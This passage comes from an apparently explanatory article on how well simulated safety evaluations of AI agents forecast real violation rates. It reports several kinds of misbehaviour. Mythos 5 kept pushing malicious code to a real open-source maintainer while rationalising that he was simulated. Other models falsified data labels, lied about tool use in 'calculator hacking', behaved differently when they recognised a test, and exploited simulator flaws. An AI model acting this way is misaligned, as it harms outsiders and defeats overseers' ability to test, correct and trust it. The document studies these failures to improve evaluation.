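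Both tricks could distort a violation rate measured in real sessions. An evaluator who discards sessions with broken calls would drop many of the hardest tasks from the sample. An agent that asks questions instead of editing has fewer chances to do harm. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1% of its edits. If it goes from ten edits per session to five, the expected number of violations per session falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although each edit is as risky as before. Real sessions remove the simulator's errors, but an agent can still learn to exploit any metric that affects its reward.

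Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who are trying to get work done will notice. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Their argument is convincing for problems that users notice quickly. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if a user discovers a week later that a file is missing, the discovery comes too late to affect that feedback.

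Frequent updates also make a violation rate from real sessions harder to interpret. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a week of sessions would cover more than 30 versions. A change in the weekly rate could then come from the users, their tasks or any of the updates.

### Pausing the world while the agent thinks

Simulations of robots often pause while the model decides what to do. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much this pause affects safety scores. They built a simulated city in which a delivery agent follows 36 routes past pedestrians, vehicles and hazards such as oil patches. At each step, a model that can read images and text sees the view from the agent's camera and chooses to move, turn or wait. Eight models attempted every route in the most crowded setting, once with the city paused during each decision and once with it running, which gave 288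 matched pairs.

The agents reached their destination in 91.3% of the runs where the city was paused and 94.1% of the runs where it kept moving, so the safety problem was not visible in the task success rate. The share of runs completed without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% (57 runs) with pausing to 0.7% (2 runs) without it, and collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per run. About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was still thinking, which can't happen when the city is paused. Collisions while the agent was moving also nearly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38 per run, probably in part because the scene had changed since the model last saw it.

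The order of the models changed too.

| Model | Seconds per decision, city running | Collisions per run, city paused | Collisions per run, city running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.28 | 18.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 4.53 | 20.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 | 2.53 | 29.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 | 2.83 | 33.03 |
| Inkling | 31.2 | 1.22 | 36.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 5.42 | 36.78 |
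| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 42.8 | 4.00 | 71.03 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 | 2.69 | 78.36 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. It is about −0.05 for the two collision columns. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused test but came fifth once the city was running.

The total time a model spends deciding in each run explains 93.4% of the variation in collisions across the eight models, though eight data points are too few to establish the cause. Averaged over three levels of crowding, Fable took 5.9 seconds for each of about 59 decisions, or roughly 350 seconds per run, while Grok took about 2,460 seconds per run. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort above its default, collisions during movement fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. A test that pauses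 the simulation while the model thinks would have recorded only the decrease.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures to real robots. Both versions of the city are simulated. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because only the running city's instructions said that the surroundings kept changing while the model reasoned and advised safer actions in busy scenes. A single long contact can count as several collisions, so 40.68 collisions are not necessarily 40 separate accidents. The worst accidents were slightly rarer in the running city, where vehicle collisions ended 17 runs, compared with 25 in the paused city. The agents also lacked the fast secondary controller that stops some robots when somebody steps in front of them.

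Xu and colleagues measured chance variation on only eight routes and four models. Across three versions of the traffic and pedestrians, Sol averaged 21.9 collisions with a standard deviation of 2.2, while DeepSeek averaged 55.1 with a standard deviation of 19.3. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Fable and Grok.

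A coding agent can face the same problem. It may list the files in a folder, think for 40 seconds and then delete everything it considers temporary, including a file the user saved in the meantime. If only the agent can change files in the simulation, this violation can't occur and the measured violation rate will be too low. In Codex's training, OpenAI added a simulated user who edits files while the agent works, which brings back some of this risk.

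### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Robotics researchers were measuring how well simulated scores matched real ones well before tool-using language models became common. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory room and built a copy of it in Habitat, a simulator recently used for a navigation competition. They had nine reinforcement-learning agents steer a robot around cardboard obstacles to a given point. Each agent made three attempts at each of five routes in each of three room layouts, both in simulation and on a real robot, for a total of 810 runs.

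They summarised the match with a sim-to-real correlation coefficient. If agent i scores s_i in simulation and r_i in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, the coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² · Σ (r_i − r̄)² ).

A coefficient of 1 means the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With settings close to those of the competition, the coefficient for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the coefficient was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

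Much of the problem came from a flaw in Habitat that let agents slide along a wall when they hit it instead of stopping. The agents had learned to use this to cut corners, and the simulator measured their progress along straight lines that sometimes passed through walls. On the real robot, a bump sensor stopped the movement at first contact, and the collision would have counted against the robot. This is a transition gap, but training made it worse than a random error because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score.

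Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and only 5 pairs of agents changed order. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine agents and the same room.

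Newer simulators can do better, at least on some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares robot policies' simulated results with their results in RoboArena, a separate evaluation on real robots. For picking up objects, with 752 real tasks, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real runs. Unlike Kadian and colleagues' study, *MolmoSpaces* does not pair each real run with a simulated copy of the same room, so its correlations show that the policies' overall scores agree, but not whether individual runs match.

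Simulated rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones, so developers need real measurements to find the scale. Suppose three agents have violation rates of 1%, 2% and 3% in simulation and 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% in reality. Both the Pearson and the rank correlation are exactly 1, yet every simulated rate is five times too high. A developer could still use the simulated rates to choose the safest agent. But a developer who only releases agents with a real rate below 0.5% would wrongly reject two of the three. If the real rates were five times higher than the simulated ones, the correlation would still be 1, but the error would be much more serious because it could lead the developer to release unsafe agents.

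The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Kadian and colleagues' experiment. One agent had a path score of 0.80 in the original simulator and 0.58 on the robot. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the agent's simulated score fell to 0.44. The estimate went from much too high to too low, even though the correlation between simulated and real scores across all nine agents had improved.

A correlation also applies only to agents like those in the study. If a developer trains a new agent in the same simulator, the agent may learn to exploit another flaw like the sliding walls. Its simulated score would then rise with no matching improvement on the robot, and the developer couldn't detect this from the old correlation.

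## What changes when the agent recognises a test

Flaws in a simulator can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. If every file in a project folder has the same creation time, a coding agent may infer that somebody staged the folder, and may then treat the files either more or less carefully than a real user's.

Evaluation awareness covers three things that evaluators have to measure separately. An agent may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may mention in its reasoning, unprompted, that it could be in a test. Or it may act differently because it has recognised the test. Only the change in behaviour biases a violation rate. If an agent writes "this looks like a test" in every session but deletes the same files it would delete in real use, its score is accurate.

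### How evaluators measure awareness

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's ability to recognise tests in two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads one transcript from a test and one from real use, then picks the one more likely to be the test. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In post-hoc questioning, the evaluators load a finished session into the model's context and ask whether it was an evaluation. A high rate of "yes" means little by itself, because the model might also say "yes" about real sessions, so the evaluators ask about those too.

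Evaluators count unprompted mentions by having a language model search the agent's reasoning and messages for signs that it suspects a test. An agent may recognise a test much more often than it mentions one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended rather than how capable it is. When the researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation had been for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

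Counting mentions of a test only works if the agent writes down its suspicions and the evaluator can read them. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the case study, but the Institute had no access to its reasoning. Developers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, though in one audit either method alone would have missed most of what the other found. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 6.5% of turns in that audit had an internal signal but no mention, 0.8% had a mention but no internal signal, and 0.3% had both. Another 9.4% were ambiguous.

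None of these measures shows that an agent acted differently. OpenAI has a monitor read the agent's reasoning and flag cases where thoughts about grading or monitoring seem to have led to the behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that these judgements don't establish the cause. To find the cause, an evaluator has to run an experiment that keeps the task the same, changes what the agent has reason to think about its situation, and compares the violation rates.

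### Two beliefs with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues use "evaluation awareness" for an agent's assumption that "my safety is being tested". An agent that assumes this may behave better than usual, which makes the measured violation rate too low. They use "simulation awareness" for the assumption that "nothing here is real", which may lead the agent to stop avoiding damage and make the rate too high. An agent can also hold both assumptions, or hold neither but still recognise that it is in some kind of test, such as a hacking competition.

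Suppose the agent makes the first assumption in a share a of simulated sessions and the second in a share b, and never both. If its violation rate is r when it makes neither, the measured rate is

v(sim) = (1 − a − b) · r + a · r_tested + b · r_unreal.

Take a coding agent with r = 2%. In 30% of simulated sessions it assumes a safety test and commits no violations, and in 10% it assumes that the files are fake and commits violations in 10%. The measured rate is

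0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.2%,

which is close to 2% only because the two errors nearly cancel. If a better simulator then convinces the agent that the files are real, but it still suspects a safety test just as often, the measured rate falls to 0.7 × 2% = 1.4%. The simulator has improved and the score has become less accurate. A single figure for "awareness" that combines both assumptions can't show which way the score is off.

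### Mythos 5 and the July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the evaluation. The model called its targets "personas", so one possible explanation was that it thought they were simulated and would have left real people alone.

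Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by re-creating the situation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to keep working. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise or that an attack would affect real people. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

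With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications had almost no effect on its behavior, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured a simulated maintainer. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as an attack progressed. Another model, judging only the tool results, found that they were evidence against that answer in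 18 of 25 runs and supported it in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but admit that their evidence for this is indirect. If they are right that the reasoning is motivated, an evaluator can't correct a score by discarding the runs in which the agent claims that nothing is real. The agent may make that claim because it has already decided to attack, so discarding those runs would remove violations from the sample and make the agent look safer than it is.

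Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

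The Institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. The final stage of an attack was trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Runs in which the model stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
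| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

In a majority of runs, most models considered whether online services such as code-hosting sites were simulated. All except Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both claims. Mythos 5's high attack rate shows that a model can attack often without dismissing its tools as fake. Among the three OpenAI models, those that attacked more also claimed more often that the services were simulated, so disbelief may have inflated Astra's attack rate. Astra is also the most capable of the three, which could explain part of the difference.

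The newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked, but they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

They recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when real people were involved. This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether an agent will ever behave this way. The 60% is still not a forecast for real hacking exercises, because the size of any bias is unknown.

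A separate report on Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), shows how unreliable a model's remarks about its surroundings can be. Astra found real mistakes in the simulation, but it also counted 63 characters in a 64-character code and took this as a sign that the environment was simulated. Within a single run, it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. It sometimes attacked after stating that it should treat everything as real.

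In the early version of the simulation, Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs. The Institute then made the simulation considerably more realistic, and 29% of about 500 runs in the new version reached the final stage. If most of the attacks had happened because Astra did not believe the simulation was real, greater realism should have reduced them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the versions may also have differed in other ways, such as run length.

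### Suspicious surroundings and suspicious tasks

An agent may suspect a test because its surroundings look artificial or because the task looks like a typical test. For example, a coding agent might become cautious whenever somebody asks it to delete backups, because the request looks like a test. If it is equally cautious when a real user makes the same request, the simulated score is correct for that task. Artificial surroundings are a bigger problem because real sessions don't have them, so the agent may be less cautious there.

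The Institute's case study separated clues in the task from clues in its surroundings, using records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised each real session as a task, and the researchers ran these tasks in a simulator. They built it on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tools for another. They also copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing a session. Since the tasks came from real use, a model that could still pick out the simulated sessions would have to be relying on the surroundings.

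The models could barely tell these simulated sessions from real ones. Most were less accurate than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. But they could still distinguish the Institute's safety tests from real sessions. In those tests, the model worked as a research assistant in an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models often explained their judgments by citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation. The Institute had made the setting convincing, but it had no real sessions with such tasks for comparison.

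The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, compared with 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. The models didn't always believe they were in a test when they mentioned one, and they often went on to treat the situation as real. Even so, the absence of sabotage in scenarios the models could recognise as tests is weaker evidence of safety than its absence in ordinary coding sessions would be.

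Petri's results can also understate a model's awareness of being tested. When the model's output expresses suspicion, the simulator may go back to an earlier point and try something else, so the last version of the conversation contains fewer suspicious remarks than the whole run. Souly and colleagues therefore reported results for the last version, for any version and for the average over all versions.

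### Making simulations harder to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents two techniques for making tests more realistic. The first, critique refinement, improves each message or tool result before the agent sees it. The simulator drafts four candidates and revises each one twice, each time after criticism from a second copy of the model under test. The copy then compares the versions in pairs and chooses the one it judges most like real use, which goes into the session.

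The second technique, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the model inside the real harness for its product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. DISH intercepts the traffic so that the simulator can supply the responses.

To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model chose the simulated transcript. It would be about 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart.

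| Model | All scenarios: standard Petri | All scenarios: critique refinement | Coding scenarios: standard Petri | Coding scenarios: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The relative gains are large, but the models still identified most of the simulations. The coding comparison used only 24 scenarios, and only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining DISH with critique refinement worked better than either alone, raising GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. DISH alone did not reduce how often models mentioned a test. With critique refinement added, Claude Opus 4.7's average awareness score fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement can evidently remove these mentions even though the model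 can still recognise the test when asked.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the case study's comparison, using the opening requests of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Even with the better of the two techniques, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the case study, the best model's accuracy was 62%, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The win rates may be lower because newer models are better at spotting simulations, but the two comparisons also used different sessions and worded the question differently.

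When critique refinement made the sessions more realistic, an overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The technique also changed the tasks, so the increases don't by themselves show that the first three agents had behaved better in the less realistic sessions because they recognised a test. It replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones that came up gradually in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with more of these. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic sessions no longer contained the situations that provoked it.

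The sessions also followed their original scenarios less closely. For GPT-5.5, the adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found that the gains in realism persisted among sessions that stayed on topic, so drift doesn't explain them. But measuring how awareness affects the violation rate requires keeping the task the same, which critique refinement doesn't guarantee. Ahlqvist and colleagues also point out that the method gives the tested model influence over its own test, which a model could in principle exploit, though they saw no sign of this.

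### Whether awareness explains Astra's low scores

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed sessions of internal coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's lower rate of serious flags by excluding the tasks where either model had voiced awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

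This check would miss an agent that becomes suspicious mainly when a task offers an opportunity to misbehave. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. If Astra had voiced awareness in 9.6% of tasks, or about 5,200, and without that awareness would have committed a serious violation in 1% of those, it would have had about 52 more flags. The same assumption adds about 15 for Sol. The totals would then be 86 for Astra and 88 for Sol, nearly eliminating Astra's advantage. There is no evidence that 1% is the right figure, but serious flags are so rare that a small effect in the suspicious sessions could matter.

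Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found far more awareness of being tested in its own tests. Astra voiced it in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days. It had taken a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6, in a system card passage that Ivanov quoted in a forum post.

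The caution is reasonable, but voiced awareness alone can't explain the size of some improvements. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had voiced awareness in half the runs and falsified no labels in those, but behaved like Sol in the rest, its rate would have been 18%, about a hundred times the observed rate. To explain the whole difference, recognition would have had to prevent falsification in more than 99% of the runs, mostly without appearing in the reasoning.

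Some critics think Astra may plausibly recognise a test without saying so. Astra got a perfect result on the honeypot test, which offers an easier but off-limits target, but the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the situation was contrived and probably easy to recognise. According to the post, Astra's reasoning mentioned grading in at least half the runs, and Astra may have been aware of the test in others without mentioning it. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, notes that Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than the counts suggest. OpenAI found that Astra also has more control over what appears in its reasoning.

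Other evidence from the honeypot test weakens the critics' case. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning about grading there was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot had been set up and still attacked in more than half the runs, so recognising a test evidently doesn't always stop a model from misbehaving. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, raised a third possibility in a comment that Transformer quotes. He suspects that OpenAI suppressed particular kinds of misbehaviour without changing the drives behind them. Astra could then score well on these tests without recognising them, and still misbehave in other situations.

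The most direct evidence of how much awareness matters comes from altering a model's internal activity. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content and to AI safety. The model's voiced awareness fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the experiment, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The model still behaved well in most cases when it was less able to recognise the test, which is reassuring because it suggests that recognition doesn't explain all of the good conduct. However, an increase to 9% would be serious for a developer who had read the original 0% as a violation rate.

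The increase doesn't prove that recognition had been preventing the misbehaviour. Suppressing features can damage a model in general, and a feature that represents suspicious content may also help an agent notice scams. An evaluator could check this by suppressing unrelated features equally strongly on the same tasks. If misbehaviour rose only when the evaluator suppressed the awareness features, and the model still did ordinary work just as well, the loss of recognition would be the likelier cause. If suppressing either set of features had the same effect, we could conclude little about awareness from the increase.

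An evaluator can also vary the information given to the agent, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. A coding agent could receive the same cleanup job with no hint of a test, with credible evidence that somebody is assessing its safety, or with credible evidence that all the files are disposable copies. If the violation rate stayed the same in all three conditions, recognition would be unlikely to explain a low score on that job. If the rate fell with evidence of a safety test and rose with evidence that the files were disposable, the differences would show how much each belief can bias the score. However, the agent would have to believe the evidence, and Mythos 5's runs show that a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones that guide its actions.

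## Replaying past sessions to forecast real violation rates

Because replays start from real conversations, their mix of requests roughly matches real use, and few of the requests look staged. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method it calls deployment simulation, which uses replays to forecast violation rates. It also compared the forecasts with the rates it measured after release.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

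Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the candidate (the model awaiting release) write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list of categories. They then freeze the graders, which are language models with written instructions for recognising each category. The forecast for each category is the share of responses that the graders flag for it. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

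To forecast GPT-5.4's violation rates in real use, the researchers had it answer in conversations recorded with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They used the violation rates measured in those answers as their estimates.

Each replay covers only the next response. If a candidate tended to talk users into something harmful over many messages, a replay could show this only where the older model had already brought the conversation close to that point. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve results in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their claim is easier to believe for harassment, which a grader can often spot in one response, than for slow manipulation.

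The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast violation rates in 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

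Two simpler forecasts serve as baselines for the replays. The first reuses each violation rate from the previous model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail on these prompts far more often than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment prompts, while its harassment rate in ordinary traffic, estimated from replays, was about 0.056% of turns.

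To turn these failure rates into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category to data from the three earlier models, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the real rate. They then read GPT-5.4's forecast off the line. Forecasts from a line fitted to only three points can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns. The replays had forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

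### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers predicted whether a violation would become more or less common by comparing the candidate's replayed rate with the older model's replayed rate. An error that inflates both rates by the same factor doesn't affect the predicted direction.

Nine categories of disallowed content over three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and Challenging Prompts did in 7. Part of the gap comes from extremism, where none of the four models failed any of the prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change at each release, and the researchers counted all three predictions as misses. Without extremism, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 changes, the replays were right in 20 and the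 prompts in 16.

The replays' successful forecast for extremism is based on very few flagged responses. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 turns corresponds to two or three flags in 200,000 replays.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast from replays | GPT-5.4, real use |
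|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, publicly recording their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. The first was that replays would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming nothing had changed. The results did not support this. The replays were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have favoured the replays.

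The second hypothesis was that replays would beat Challenging Prompts. They did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but how the researchers arrived at this figure makes it less convincing. Their first forecasts, filed on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, gave p = 0.13. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates the next day. The new forecasts gave p = 0.006. The researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it raised p to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts from before the release did not convincingly beat either baseline.

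The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in real traffic more often than about 3 times in 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the roughly 700,000 real conversations audited, and the audit found no new kind. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit finds every kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

### Why large changes are easier to forecast

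Replay forecasts were more likely to improve on the old rate in categories whose real rate changed a lot. The forecast was closer than the old rate to the new real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

OpenAI puts the median error of its forecasts at a factor of 1.5. If every replay forecast were wrong by exactly that much, using the old rate as the forecast would be more accurate when a rate rose from 20 to 22 per 100,000, since the old rate would be off by a factor of only 1.1. The replay would be more accurate if the rate rose from 20 to 60, because the old rate would then be off by a factor of 3. Williams and colleagues explain their result similarly, noting that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's and that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most where rates have changed little.

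However, splitting the categories by size of change biases the comparison against the old rates, because any category that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 is one where the old rate was wrong by at least that much. Nobody can identify these categories before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success in predicting the direction of large changes, but leaves out the failed comparison with the old rates.

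Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and deployment. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are good, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also close, at factors of about 1.47 for the replays and 1.53 for the reused rates.

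Replays can warn of changes in a category's violation rate. The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replays forecast the new rate to within 5%. A forecast based on the old rate would have missed the increase.

### The calculator hacking miss

In what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

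The scoring rule in the preregistered test punishes such a miss heavily. It is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under a given forecast. If N is the number of turns and K the number of violations, the score of a forecast p is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. For rare events, the replay forecast p scores worse than the old rate b by approximately

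θ · ln(b / p) + p − b,

where θ = K/N is the real rate. With rates per 100,000 turns, calculator hacking gives 35.2 × ln(11.0 / 1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 points against the replays. Fabricated facts cost them about 100 points, and lying about tools won them 97. The total over all 20 categories was 65 points against them. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would have turned the total in their favour, so the overall result depends heavily on a few categories.

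To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the ratio between the real rate and the forecast into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The first factor compares real use with a replay that uses the same model and the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The second compares the same model in new and old conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed conversation mix.

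The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser tool, so any difference in how that tool behaved in the replays could have suppressed it. Replaying more conversations would not have helped, because the same flaw would have affected them all.

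The replays did much better at detecting calculator hacking. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the traffic they studied, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

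### Rates that change without a new model

Forecasting "GPT-5.4's rate" assumes that the model has a single rate. Williams and colleagues tracked earlier models week by week and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. In the quarter of categories with the most variation, the rate varied more between deployments, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

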